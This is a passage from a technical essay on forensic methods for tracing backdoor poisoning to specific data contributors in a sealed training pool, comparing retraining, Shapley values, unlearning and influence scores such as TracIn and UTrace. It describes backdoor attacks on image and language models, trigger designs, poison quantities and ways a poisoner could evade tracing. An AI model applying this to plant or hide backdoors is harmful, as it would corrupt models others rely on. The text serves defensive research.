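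The narrower question seems the right one for an inquiry because the released model caused the trouble, but a fixed seed doesn't make a borderline backdoor stable. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training routines are not smooth, so a small change in the weight given to an example can change the result erratically. Removing A's 100,000 harmless examples is a large change, and it could tip a borderline run either way. Fixed seeds are useful for checking that the enclave can reproduce the released model. Repeated runs with different seeds are safer for assigning blame, because they show whether removing a contributor makes a consistent difference.

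### Two poisoners can protect each other

Retraining without one contributor can't show who planted a backdoor if two contributors supply the same poison. Suppose contributor H also sends 500 examples with the coloured square. If either G or H is left out, the other's examples still plant the backdoor. All ten retrained models therefore have it, so every contributor's measured effect is zero, and more seeds will not help.

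*UTrace* proves a version of this for idealised training. It assumes that some parameter setting achieves the lowest possible loss on both the clean data distribution μ_c and the poisoned distribution μ_p. Then for any mixture αμ_c + (1 − α)μ_p with 0 < α < 1, the best models are exactly those that are best on both distributions. Removing one of several poisoners only changes α, so the set of best models stays the same. A backdoor easily meets this condition, because clean inputs don't contain the trigger and a large enough model can learn both behaviours.

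Real training doesn't reach this ideal, since Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents were too few to create a backdoor. The number that each poisoner supplies therefore matters. The table below assumes that a backdoor needs exactly 250 poisoned examples and that training has no noise.

| Poisoned examples | Whose removal stops the backdoor? | Whose data plant it alone? | Shapley value |
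|---|---|---|---|
| G 500 | G | G | G 1 |
| G 500, H 500 | Nobody's | G, H | G ½, H ½ |
| G 125, H 125 | G, H | Nobody's | G ½, H ½ |
| G 125, H 125, J 125 | Nobody's | Nobody's | G ⅓, H ⅓, J ⅓ |

Training on each contributor's data alone would catch G and H in the second row. Ten runs on a tenth of the pool take about as much compute as one full run. A model trained on so little data may not behave like the released one, but the finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data suggests that the backdoor would often still appear.

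Both tests fail on the last row because any two of the three poisoners have enough between them, but none has enough alone. The enclave would have to retrain without each pair of contributors, which takes 45 runs for ten contributors. A larger group of poisoners could require removing three or four contributors at a time, and training on every possible subset would take 1,024 runs.

### Sharing the blame

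The results from all 1,024 subsets can be combined into a Shapley value for each contributor. Let n be the number of contributors and U(S) the attack success after training on the data of the group S. The Shapley value of contributor i is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)]

where the sum runs over all groups S that do not include i. The formula is easier to picture as a queue. The contributors join the pool in a random order, the enclave retrains after each arrival, and each contributor gets credit for the change it causes. If G and H each have enough poison, whichever arrives first causes the backdoor and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of all orders, so each gets one half.

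This fixes the zero scores but loses a distinction that matters for blame. G and H get one half each whether either could have planted the backdoor alone or both were needed. These cases differ in the table's other two columns. Each member's share also shrinks as the group grows, so ten equal poisoners would get a tenth each, which might fall below a threshold set for a single culprit.

Investigators can use a random sample of subsets instead of all of them. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did this for individual images. They trained many classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and then fitted a linear formula for each test image,

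g(S) = θ_0 + Σ θ_j 1[j ∈ S]

which predicts how firmly a model trained on S will give the right answer. Each training image j adds its weight θ_j if it is in S. The predictions correlated with the average results of real training at above 0.99. Ilyas and colleagues also found that for about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images made the answer wrong. An ordinary correct answer can thus depend on a small group of examples, and strong dependence on someone's data is not in itself a sign of tampering.

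To fit datamodels, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models on random halves of the 50,000 images, and 3.15 million across all the subset sizes they tried. Each half-size model took 17 seconds on one A100 GPU, so a machine with eight of them could train 40,000 a day and finish the 300,000 in about a week. If each model took a day to train on one machine, training 300,000 would take that machine over 800 years. Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, mention that a later use of datamodels to remove data from a trained model still needed more than 10,000 models.

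Tracing the fault to a contributor is much easier, because there are ten unknowns instead of 50,000. Suppose the enclave tosses a coin to decide whether to include each contributor in a run. If G and H each supplied enough poison to plant the backdoor, about a quarter of the runs will contain neither and will lack it. Anyone whose data were in one of those runs didn't plant the backdoor alone. Forty runs, each on about half the pool, have roughly a 96% chance of clearing all eight honest contributors in this way. That takes less computation than retraining without each of the 45 pairs, and nobody has to guess the number of poisoners. But the calculation assumes a reliable trigger test, and runs without the backdoor become rare when there are many poisoners.

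### Unlearning in place of retraining

Approximate unlearning is a cheaper substitute. It starts from the finished model and trains it a little further, so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, use it to search for poisoned examples in groups:

1. For every training example, the program computes the gradient that would push the model's last layer towards giving all classes equal probability. This is a rough measure of what the model would lose by forgetting the example.
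2. It sorts the examples into two clusters with similar gradients.
3. It takes one cluster and fine-tunes a copy of the model to give equal probabilities on those examples, while keeping the correct labels on the rest.
4. It tests the copy on the faulty input. If the loss for the attacker's answer has not gone up, the cluster was not responsible, and the program discards it.
5. It divides the remaining examples again, and stops when it can discard no more.

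This took at most four rounds in the attacks that Shan and colleagues examined closely. Across six kinds of attack, three of them clean-label, at least 98.4% of the examples the program identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of all the poisoned examples. Tracing one fault took 11 minutes for a backdoor in CIFAR-10 and about three and a half hours for one in a set of 2.6 million face images.

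These results come from outside an enclave, with full access to the data. In the backdoor tests on images, poison also made up 10% of the training set, while G's poison made up only 0.05% of the ten contributors' pool. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that Poison Forensics did less well when the training data were unbalanced, and data from ten different organisations could easily be unbalanced.

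An enclave could run the search and release only the number of suspect examples per contributor. But discarding clusters can leak information. *UTrace* considers the same search under secure multi-party computation (MPC), cryptography that lets several servers compute on data none of them can read. Each round would have to process the entire training set, because skipping the discarded examples would reveal which ones they were. An enclave has a similar problem if the machine's operator can see which parts of memory it reads.

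*Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning* (Lycklama, Küchler and colleagues, 2022) describes a method, called Camel in later work, for tracing a fault to a contributor under MPC. Camel unlearns each contributor's whole dataset in turn and checks whether this corrects the model's wrong output. With ten contributors, this takes ten rounds of fine-tuning instead of ten full training runs. According to *UTrace*, Camel works well with one malicious contributor and less well when the poisoned data is spread across several.

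### Unlearning is not forgetting

Retraining removes a contributor's examples. Unlearning keeps them and teaches the model to be unsure about them, which can lead to a different verdict. *UTrace* works out the difference for an idealised model that learns its training data perfectly. Let p be the model's confidence in the attacker's answer when it sees the trigger, K the number of classes, and r the share of all the poison that the program unlearns. If the trigger never appears in honest data, the confidence after unlearning is

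p′ = p + r (1/K − p)

Suppose there are ten classes, p = 1, and G and H hold equal amounts of poison. Unlearning G's data gives r = ½ and lowers the confidence to 0.55, and unlearning H's data does the same. Unlearning an honest contributor's data leaves the confidence at 1, so unlearning identifies both poisoners. Retraining without either G or H would also leave it at 1, so exact retraining identifies neither. An approximation that imitated retraining more closely would lose this advantage.

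The same formula shows how a poisoner could hide. If the poison is spread over many contributors, r is small for each of them and the confidence barely changes. The confidence also changes little if the backdoor is weak, with p not far above 1/K. *UTrace* reports attacks that evade unlearning, only some of which were designed to do so.

An honest contributor could also be wrongly blamed. The squares from contributor C's scanner break the assumption that the trigger never appears in honest data. Suppose most of C's images have the label that the attacker wants. Unlearning them would make the model unsure about pictures with a square, so its confidence in the attacker's label would fall and C would look guilty. If the enclave retrained without C, G's examples would still plant the backdoor, and C would be cleared. This case follows from how unlearning works, but nobody seems to have tested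 it.

True retraining can also check which examples an unlearning search has missed. Schoepf (2024) warns in *Potion* that if investigators remove only the poison they have found and retrain, the rest can bring the trigger back. This depends on how much remains. If a search finds 97% of G's 500 examples, the 15 left are probably too few. If it finds half, the remaining 250 would be enough for the gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' work.

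The two methods therefore work better together. Unlearning each contributor in turn could produce a short list, say G, H and C. The enclave could then retrain without all three, to see whether the list includes enough of the poisoners to stop the backdoor, and then with each one put back alone. Running five seeds for each of these four combinations would take 20 training runs, compared with 55 for leaving out every contributor in turn. This would identify both G and H and clear C.

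## Can influence scores be computed on sealed data?

For the ten contributors, influence scores could replace 20 or 55 training runs with one gradient calculation on the finished model or on a few checkpoints. Statisticians have used the method since the 1970s to find the observations that a fitted model depends on most. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

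### Giving one example more weight

Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(z_i, θ)

Koh and Liang give one example, z, a small extra weight ε. Training then minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ) and arrives at slightly different parameters, θ̂ + Δ. The change Δ follows in four steps:

1. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.
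2. For a small Δ, this is approximately ∇R(θ̂) + H Δ + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how the average loss curves around θ̂.
3. Since θ̂ was the minimum before the change, ∇R(θ̂) = 0. This leaves Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).
4. Leaving z out of training amounts to setting ε = −1/n, which moves the parameters by (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Multiplying this movement by the gradient for the faulty input, z_f, gives the change in the loss on that input:

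influence(z, z_f) = (1/n) ∇L(z_f, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The label on z_f is the attacker's answer, not the correct one. A positive score means the model would be less likely to give that answer if z had been left out of training.

The gradient for the faulty input shows which parameter changes would affect the attacker's answer. The training example's gradient shows how that example pushes the parameters, and it tends to be large when the model fits the example badly. The inverse curvature, H⁻¹, accounts for all the other examples. If a parameter change would raise the loss on many of them, the curvature in that direction is high and one example can't move the model far. If the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, H⁻¹ divides the gradient by 10 in the first direction and multiplies it by 10 in the second. Few of the pool's million images contain the coloured square, so the curvature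 may well be low in the directions that change how the model responds to it, and there 500 examples can have a large effect.

Koh and Liang left H⁻¹ out of the influence calculation for a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training image of a 7 then seemed to help the model recognise a particular test image of a 7, although many made the model less certain.

The Hessian H of a model with a million parameters has a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang never write it out. For each faulty input z_f, they compute H⁻¹∇L(z_f) by repeatedly multiplying H by a vector, and each multiplication takes about as much compute as a gradient. They then take the inner product of the result with every training gradient.

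In a very flat direction, a curvature of 0.0001 becomes a factor of 10,000 when inverted, so a small error in the gradient can dominate the score. A negative curvature reverses the sign of that direction's contribution. The usual remedy is damping, which replaces H with H + λI, where I is the identity matrix. With λ = 0.01, the factor drops to 99, while steep directions hardly change. Fu and colleagues consider damping essential in deep networks. But damping also reduces the contribution of flat directions, where a rare trigger may have its effect, so the choice of λ could change which examples look responsible.

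### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped), that it has second derivatives everywhere, and that training has reached its minimum. Deep networks usually violate all three assumptions. Their loss surfaces have many dips and ridges, common components have kinks where derivatives don't exist, and engineers rarely train to exact convergence. If ∇R(θ̂) is not zero, step 3 fails.

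The scores can still be informative. For a simple digit classifier that met the assumptions, Koh and Liang's predictions closely matched the results of retraining. They also tested a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, which had not converged after 500,000 steps. With damping, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 for the 100 most influential examples. However, they measured the actual changes by removing an example and continuing to train from the existing parameters, which avoided most of the noise that comes from retraining with new random values.

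In one experiment, which resembles the case of the sealed pool of hospital records, Koh and Liang trained a simple model on 20,000 diabetic patients from over 100 American hospitals to predict who would be readmitted. The data originally included 24 children under ten, three of whom were readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who were not readmitted, leaving three who were and one who was not, and the model then made wrong predictions for many children. For one of these errors, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The problem was not apparent from the model's parameters alone, because 14 of its 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child.

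Koh and Liang leave open how to measure the effect of a whole hospital's patient data. The influence-function formula relies on the model changing very little, but removing a contributor takes away a tenth of the pool. Karchmer and colleagues note that retraining can be more accurate than influence functions where researchers can run both.

### Following the training run

TracIn, the method introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020), avoids the Hessian and the assumption of convergence. Each time training uses an example z, the parameters move by −η∇L(z, θ), and the loss on the faulty input z_f falls by about η∇L(z, θ)·∇L(z_f, θ). The example's score is the sum of these falls over training. If training uses one example at a time, the exact falls for all examples add up to the total drop in the loss on z_f.

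Replaying every step would be too expensive, so the practical version adds up the inner products at k checkpoints:

TracInCP(z, z_f) = Σ η_i ∇L(z, θ_i) · ∇L(z_f, θ_i)

On a small digit classifier, the estimated change in loss at each step correlated at 0.978 with the actual change. In another test, Garima and colleagues gave 10% of CIFAR-10's training images wrong labels and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. The top fifth of the ranking contained over 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for influence functions.

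Influence scores depend on which checkpoints are available. Late in training, the loss flattens and the gradients become tiny, and scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of a run matched the step-by-step scores better than those from the last checkpoint did. Different checkpoints also highlighted errors in different classes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, warns that using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy, but *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) reports that people often use just the last one to save computation. The contributors would do better to agree before training starts that the enclave will save several checkpoints.

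TracIn also works in a case where retraining fails, when G and H each supply enough poison on their own. At a fixed checkpoint, the gradient for one of G's images is the same whether or not H supplied a copy. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that the checkpoint version of TracIn gives identical examples identical scores. *UTrace* relies on this property to trace poison spread over several contributors.

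A high TracIn score does not establish that the backdoor would have been absent without G, or even that the model was trained on the example. Garima and colleagues note that the formula also scores examples outside the training set, estimating the effect they would have had if they had been used in training. The enclave must therefore ensure that it scores the same files it used for training.

### Why well-learned poison gets low scores

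In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) found that standard influence scores overlook poisoned examples because of differences in gradient size. A model that has learned a poisoned example well has a low loss on it, which usually means a small gradient, while a confusing but harmless example can have a large one.

Suppose the gradient for the faulty input is (1, 0). One of G's images has the gradient (0.9, 0.1), which points in almost the same direction. A difficult but legitimate image has the gradient (5, 5).

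| Training example | Gradient | Inner product with (1, 0) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| G's poisoned image | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Honest image | (5, 5) | 5 | 0.71 |

By inner product, the honest image looks more than five times as influential as the poisoned one. Cosine similarity divides by the lengths of both gradients, so only their directions count, and the poisoned image comes first. Hammoudeh and Lowd's method, gradient aggregated similarity (GAS), uses this in place of the inner product:

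GAS(z, z_f) = Σ η_i [∇L(z, θ_i) · ∇L(z_f, θ_i)] / [‖∇L(z, θ_i)‖ ‖∇L(z_f, θ_i)‖]

To show the problem, they trained a classifier to separate frogs from a class that combined aeroplanes with handwritten zeros. The training set had 150 zeros among about 10,000 photographs. When the model classified a new zero, the standard methods consistently failed to rank the 150 training zeros as highly influential, as they should have. Normalising the scores improved the rankings up to 25-fold on a measure that combines precision and recall. In attacks on image, speech and text models, GAS often found every malicious example without flagging any clean ones.

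The normalised score no longer estimates how much an example reduced the loss. An example that hardly moved the model at a checkpoint can score as highly as one that moved it a lot, so GAS is better for ranking suspect examples than for measuring their effects. *UTrace* also assumes that honest examples rarely line up closely with the faulty input. Contributor C's scanner images could break this assumption if they have both the coloured square and the label the attacker wants.

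Hammoudeh and Lowd also use the scores to decide whether an input is the target of an attack. Ordinary inputs tend to have many weak influences, while a target has an unusual number of very strong ones. An enclave could use this test to reject some false reports, which CalTrain's nearest-neighbour search cannot do.

### Sketches that outlast the data

A gradient contains one number for each parameter, so a single training example's gradient takes up 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters, according to *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026). Garima and colleagues therefore compress each gradient into a short list of numbers, called a gradient sketch.

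They multiply the gradient by a random matrix P, with p columns, one per parameter, and a much smaller number of rows, d. Each entry of P comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. For two gradients u and v,

(Pu) · (Pv) = uᵀ(PᵀP)v

Each diagonal entry of PᵀP is the sum of d squares that average 1/d, so its expected value is 1. The other entries are sums of products of independent numbers with mean 0, so their expected value is 0. PᵀP is therefore the identity matrix on average, so the expected inner product of the sketches is u·v.

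Each result will have some error, typically about ‖u‖‖v‖/√d for unrelated gradients. With d = 1,000, this changes a cosine by about 0.03, and the largest error among a million unrelated examples would be around 0.15. That is small compared with the poisoned image's 0.99 in the table, but it could hide a weak effect.

For a network trained on 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, Garima and colleagues used sketches of 1,472 numbers, taken from the last layer at three checkpoints. The last layer's gradients also have a useful structure. If h is the input to that layer and e the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, the inner product for two examples is

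(e · e′)(h · h′)

Here h is the penultimate layer's output, which CalTrain normalises to make its fingerprint. A last-layer influence score is thus a fingerprint comparison multiplied by a measure of whether training on the two examples would change the model's output in the same direction. Two pictures with similar fingerprints can still have a low or negative score because their labels would change the output in different directions. *UTrace* finds that using only the last one or two layers generally makes traceback slightly less effective and much faster.

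*UTrace* writes its sketches during training, so later traceback needs neither the original data nor the people who supplied it. In a sealed pool, G would gain nothing by withholding its key or submitting clean copies, because the enclave would already have made the sketches from the files it trained on. But the contributors have to choose the layers, checkpoints and loss before anyone knows what the fault will be. The sketches also have to stay sealed because they are derived from private data.

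### What would run in the enclave

*UTrace* uses MPC instead of an enclave. Its two procedures should carry over to an enclave with few changes, but this is an inference, and the accuracy results above all come from outside enclaves.

During training:

1. The approved code decrypts the pool and starts training as usual.
2. At each chosen checkpoint it pauses and saves the parameters and the learning rate.
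3. It generates a new random matrix for that checkpoint and saves it, or the seed that produced it. Using a new matrix each time makes it less likely that one poor projection will spoil the whole result.
4. It computes the gradient for every example in the pool without updating the model, multiplies it by the matrix, and saves the sketch with the contributor's name.
5. After the last step it encrypts the training log so that only approved traceback code can open it. The contributors can then delete their data.

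When someone reports a fault:

1. A new enclave loads the traceback code, proves by attestation which code it is running, and receives the key to the log.
2. The code takes the faulty input and labels it with the answer the model gave.
3. For each checkpoint, it loads the saved parameters, computes the gradient for the faulty input, and multiplies it by that checkpoint's matrix.
4. It computes the cosine similarity between this sketch and every stored one, multiplies it by the learning rate, and adds up the results over the checkpoints.
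5. It combines the scores for each contributor and releases only the result that the contributors agreed to.

Division and square roots are slow under MPC, so *UTrace* can use the plain inner product to shortlist examples and compute cosines only for those. But the inner product tends to miss well-learned poison, so the shortlist might leave out some of G's images. In an enclave, division and square roots are ordinary processor instructions, so the code could compute the cosine for every example.

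### Models with billions of parameters

Fu and colleagues show that influence methods share one formula, which multiplies the gradient for the faulty input by an approximation of the inverse curvature and then by the training gradient. The methods for large models differ mostly in that approximation and in how they compress the gradients.

EK-FAC replaces the Hessian with the Fisher matrix, the average of each gradient multiplied by its own transpose, which can't have negative curvature. It treats the layers separately and builds each layer's part of the Fisher matrix from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, two matrices of about 17 million entries each replace one with about 280 trillion.

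TRAK replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters and calculates attributions directly for that approximation. LoGra works with projected gradients, using either a random projection or one adapted to the curvature.

With any method that stores sketches, longer sketches give better scores but take more space, more time to read, and more work to correct for curvature. *LoRIF* addresses this by storing the gradients in a low-rank form. It computed reusable scores for a 70-billion-parameter model over 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, which it describes as the first demonstration at that scale. The one-bit projection paper instead chooses its compression to keep scores accurate across many possible future queries. This suits a sealed pool, because nobody knows the trigger when the enclave writes the sketches. *Influcoder* (2026) trains a separate encoder to imitate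 the rankings that gradient-based methods produce.

MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method for attributing the behaviour of one particular model, differentiates through the whole training run to compute how that behaviour depends on each example's weight. This avoids approximating curvature, but it requires replaying the run with the original data, so stored sketches would not be enough.

Accuracy is harder to verify at this scale because doing so requires retraining. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) tests its scores by removing the most influential examples and retraining models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, but the smaller model's training set had only 2,000 texts. *LoRIF*'s retraining tests used a small language model, not the one with 70 billion parameters.

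### What an outsider would lack

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examines how well attribution works for people who cannot inspect the model's internals. Companies may withhold the trained parameters, the number and size of the layers, or even the general type of network, and some offer no way to query the model. The usual workaround is to train a proxy model on the same data and compute the scores on the proxy.

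The team measured accuracy with the linear datamodeling score. They retrained the target model on 50 random subsets of the data and ranked the subsets by the output that each retrained model gave. They then ranked the same subsets by the sum of the attribution scores of the examples in them. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean that the scores predict the order perfectly, and 0 would mean that they are useless. These are the results for TRAK:

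| Target model | Proxy with the same design and size | Smaller proxy of the same type | Different type |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, images | 0.32 | 0.21 with 1.5% of the parameters | 0.05 for logistic regression |
| Music Transformer, music | 0.46 | 0.45 with about half the parameters | Not tested |
| GPT-2, text | 0.17 | 0.16 with two-thirds of the parameters, 0.10 with 3% | Not tested |

The type of network mattered more than its size. ResNet-18 has more than twice as many parameters as ResNet-9 but a different layout, and it scored only 0.10. Training the proxies to imitate the target's outputs made little difference.

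Zhang and colleagues assume that the outsider has all the training data, and say that attribution largely fails without it. With a sealed pool, outsiders don't have all the data. A contributor with a copy of the released model could compute scores for its own 100,000 examples, but it would have nothing to compare them with. The enclave can have all the data, as well as the exact design, the parameters, the learning rates and the intermediate checkpoints.

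It could also use a smaller proxy model to save computation. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor needed about the same number of poisoned documents at every model size they tested, so a small model trained on the pool might learn G's trigger too. Nobody seems to have tested traceback this way.

Scores can be poor even with full access, as GPT-2's correlation of 0.17 shows. But a low correlation may matter less for a backdoor, because the test measures many small effects across random subsets, while a backdoor depends on a few hundred examples that push the model in the same direction.

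The team also found that scores from GPT-2 before fine-tuning reached 0.18, slightly better than the 0.16 from the fine-tuned model. The original model had never trained on the fine-tuning data, so its scores can't reflect anything learned from that data. They may mostly reflect similarity between texts, which is useful for finding suspect data but weak evidence that a contributor's data caused the fault.

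### Planted poison in language models

The evidence on whether these methods find poisoned data in language models is mixed. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) fine-tuned three language models on 5,000 instructions, 5% of them poisoned. The poisoned instructions began with the letters "TY" and had responses with altered sentiment. Gradient-based methods were consistently bad at tracing the resulting behaviour, which the paper attributes to the close similarity between clean and poisoned examples. The paper's own method, RepT, found nearly all the poisoned examples with almost no false alarms. RepT uses the model's internal representations and the gradients with respect to them, instead of gradients with respect to the parameters.

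This suggests that the enclave should store fingerprints as well as gradient sketches, since each could miss poisoned data that the other would reveal. Both would have to be in the training log before contributors delete their data.

*Daunce* (2025) had some success without access to a model's parameters. It compares how the losses on a faulty input and on each training example vary together across a set of slightly altered models. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini, its top results for inputs that set off a backdoor consistently included poisoned training examples. These results were randomly chosen illustrations, like CalTrain's three searches, and don't establish a detection rate. In a separate comparison with retraining, the method's best linear datamodeling score was 0.13.

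A good test would also include harmless examples that happen to contain the trigger, like contributor C's scans. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) sets up such a test for several models, including the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B. The 5,000 training examples include 500 that combine the trigger with a particular context and a wrong answer, and another 500 in which the trigger is harmless. A method that only looks for the trigger would flag both groups.

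Harmful examples make up 10% of the training data in that design and made up 5% in the RepT experiment. They make up 0.05% of the ten contributors' pool, so a ranking would have to place G's 500 examples above 999,500 others.

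## How reliably do the scores name the right contributor?

To find the source of the backdoor, the ten contributors only need to know whose data to suspect, not which 500 of G's examples are bad. *UTrace* therefore reduces each contributor's influence scores to a single number and outputs either a ranking of the contributors or a list of those whose number is above a threshold. The scores for individual examples stay hidden because they could help someone with membership inference.

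### An average hides the poison

An example's score comes from the cosine similarity between its gradient sketch and that of the faulty input. Suppose a perfect match scores 1, G's 500 poisoned images score 0.8 each, and its other 99,500 images average zero. G's mean score is then

(500 × 0.8 + 99,500 × 0) / 100,000 = 0.004

An honest contributor can easily exceed that. If contributor B has 2,000 more images in the attacker's chosen class than the others do, and each scores 0.3 because of its label, B's mean rises by 0.006. Summing a contributor's gradients before comparing them with the faulty input's gradient dilutes the poison in a similar way.

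The solution is to average only the k highest scores in each contributor's data:

s_i = (1/k) × (sum of the k largest scores in D_i)

With k = 32, G's score is 0.8 because poisoned images fill all 32 places. B's extra images no longer matter unless the best of them score nearly as high. The method can also work when several contributors share the poison. If four contributors evenly split the 250 documents that were enough for the gibberish backdoor, each holds at least 62, which is still enough to fill the top 32.

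With k = 1, a contributor's score depends only on its most suspicious example, so one odd but innocent image could determine it. As k grows, the score approaches the plain average. On CIFAR-10, *UTrace* found that values below 16 worked less well and that 32 suited several attacks. But the best value depends on the attack. In tests of a simple stamped trigger with four culprits, the method caught nearly all of them at k = 32 but fewer than 40% at k = 64. For another attack, the best value was 256. *UTrace* attributes the decline at high values to harmless examples entering the average, but that doesn't fully explain the drop at 64, since each culprit held about 625 poisoned images.

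Investigators of a real incident wouldn't know which kind of attack they faced, so they would have to fix k in advance. Trying several values and accusing anyone who stands out at any of them would make false accusations more likely.

### When is a score high enough?

A ranking always puts some contributor first, even when the model has made an ordinary mistake and nobody has poisoned the data, so investigators also need a threshold for accusing someone. To set it, the team trained models on clean data, collected their ordinary errors, and computed standardised scores for the contributors. It chose a threshold that only about 0.1% of these scores would exceed.

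A sealed pool makes this calibration harder because nobody knows whether the pool is clean. The contributors could calibrate on similar public data, but it may not vary between contributors as their own data does. They could also use the released model's ordinary errors on inputs without the trigger, where G's poison should have little effect. Neither substitute appears in *UTrace*. The comparison between contributors also assumes that fewer than half of them are malicious.

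### Four attacks on an image classifier

The main experiments in the 2024 version of *UTrace* (revised in 2025) used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier. The team divided the 50,000 training images among ten contributors, made one to four of the contributors malicious, and distributed the poisoned data randomly among those. Each investigation started from a single misclassification.

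The training log held sketches of the last layer's gradients at 50 checkpoints. Each sketch had only 64 numbers, so a single comparison between unrelated gradients would typically be off by about 0.125, though many of these errors cancel out across the checkpoints.

The attacks were:

- BadNets, which resembles G's attack. It stamps a trigger on images of one class and gives them the label of another.
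- A subpopulation attack, which mislabels images similar to a small group of test images, so that the model gets that group wrong.
- Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack that aims to make the model misclassify one particular test image.
- Sleeper Agent, which uses the same technique to plant a backdoor.

For comparison, the team tried approximate unlearning, the approach Camel uses. The table gives the share of culprits that each method flagged, with thresholds set for a 0.1% false positive rate.

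| Attack | Poisoned images | Gradient scores, one culprit | Gradient scores, four culprits | Unlearning, one culprit | Unlearning, four culprits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2,500 | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Subpopulation | 1,000 | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Witches' Brew | 500 | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent | 500 | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |

On BadNets, unlearning identified every culprit but flagged more innocent contributors than the gradient scores did. Its false-positive rate with one culprit was 2.47%, compared with the intended 0.1%, while the rate for the gradient scores never exceeded 0.02%. With nine honest contributors, 2.47% means about 0.22 false accusations per inquiry, compared with fewer than 0.002 for the gradient scores. The team attributes unlearning's false positives to the model's very low loss on the faulty input when it has learned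 the backdoor well. Unlearning an honest contributor's data can then change that loss by orders of magnitude, so some honest contributors are flagged by chance.

Nearly every detection rate fell as the number of culprits rose. The total amount of poison stayed the same, so four culprits each held about a quarter of it. Several culprits probably also make one another look less unusual, because the method judges each contributor against the rest.

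The Witches' Brew results are the least certain. The published rates are consistent with a sample of only 24 attacks, so the 50% detection rate would mean 12 culprits out of 24. Even so, the method clearly failed when there were four culprits, because it flagged nobody. Slightly altered images with correct labels look much like honest data, and the attacks' success rates vary widely.

### A good ranking is not a safe accusation

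The team also measured how close the culprits came to the top of the ranking. One measure was average precision. Suppose the culprits are G and H, ranked first and third. All of the names down to G are culprits, and two-thirds of the names down to H are, so the average precision is (1 + ⅔)/2, or 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1.

For Witches' Brew with four culprits, the gradient scores had an average precision of 0.91, and the top-ranked contributor was a culprit every time. But none of the culprits reached the threshold, and the investigators couldn't have told these results apart from those that ordinary errors produce.

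Unlearning ranked the culprits better than the gradient scores did for Sleeper Agent, with an average precision of at least 0.98 compared with about 0.89. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, it ranked BadNets culprits perfectly, while the gradient scores reached about 0.95.

The difference between ranking culprits and flagging them was clearest in the text experiments. The team fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and planted four kinds of trigger: a random pair of letters, a biblical style of writing, a particular sentence structure, and the sentence "I watch this 3D movie". Unlearning ranked the culprits perfectly in every test. But with the letter trigger, it flagged only 3% of lone culprits at the chosen threshold, and none when there were two or more.

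When there was only one culprit, the gradient scores flagged that contributor in 83% of cases with the letter trigger and in every case with the other three triggers. With four culprits, the share flagged ranged from 34% for the letter trigger to 85% for the biblical style. No honest contributor exceeded the threshold. These results required computing the cosine for every example, because the faster inner-product shortlist missed the relevant poison in text.

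The team trained a malware classifier on features of Windows program files and poisoned 6,000 examples, or 1% of the data. One attack set a random group of features to fixed values and changed the labels. The gradient scores identified 33% of lone culprits and 1.6% of those in groups of four. Another attack left the labels correct and altered features that the model already relied on. The scores identified every lone culprit and 98% of those in groups of four, so a clean-label attack is not always hard to trace. The team suggests that poison in important features affects the gradients more.

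Increasing the number of contributors to 20 affected the attacks differently. The method caught 89% of BadNets culprits when there were two and 43% when there were eight. It did better against subpopulation attacks than it had with ten contributors, and still caught 60% of culprits when there were eight. But with two culprits, the false-positive rate for subpopulation attacks was 0.4%, four times the target.

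A ranking could still supply a short list of contributors to test by retraining. Investigators who know the trigger can also gather more evidence by stamping it on a hundred new images and combining the scores from all the wrong answers. The team says that tracing clean-label attacks may require more of these wrong answers. Witches' Brew makes them difficult to get, because it targets a single image and has no trigger to copy. Nobody seems to have measured how much the extra wrong answers would help.

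### Attacks built to defeat unlearning

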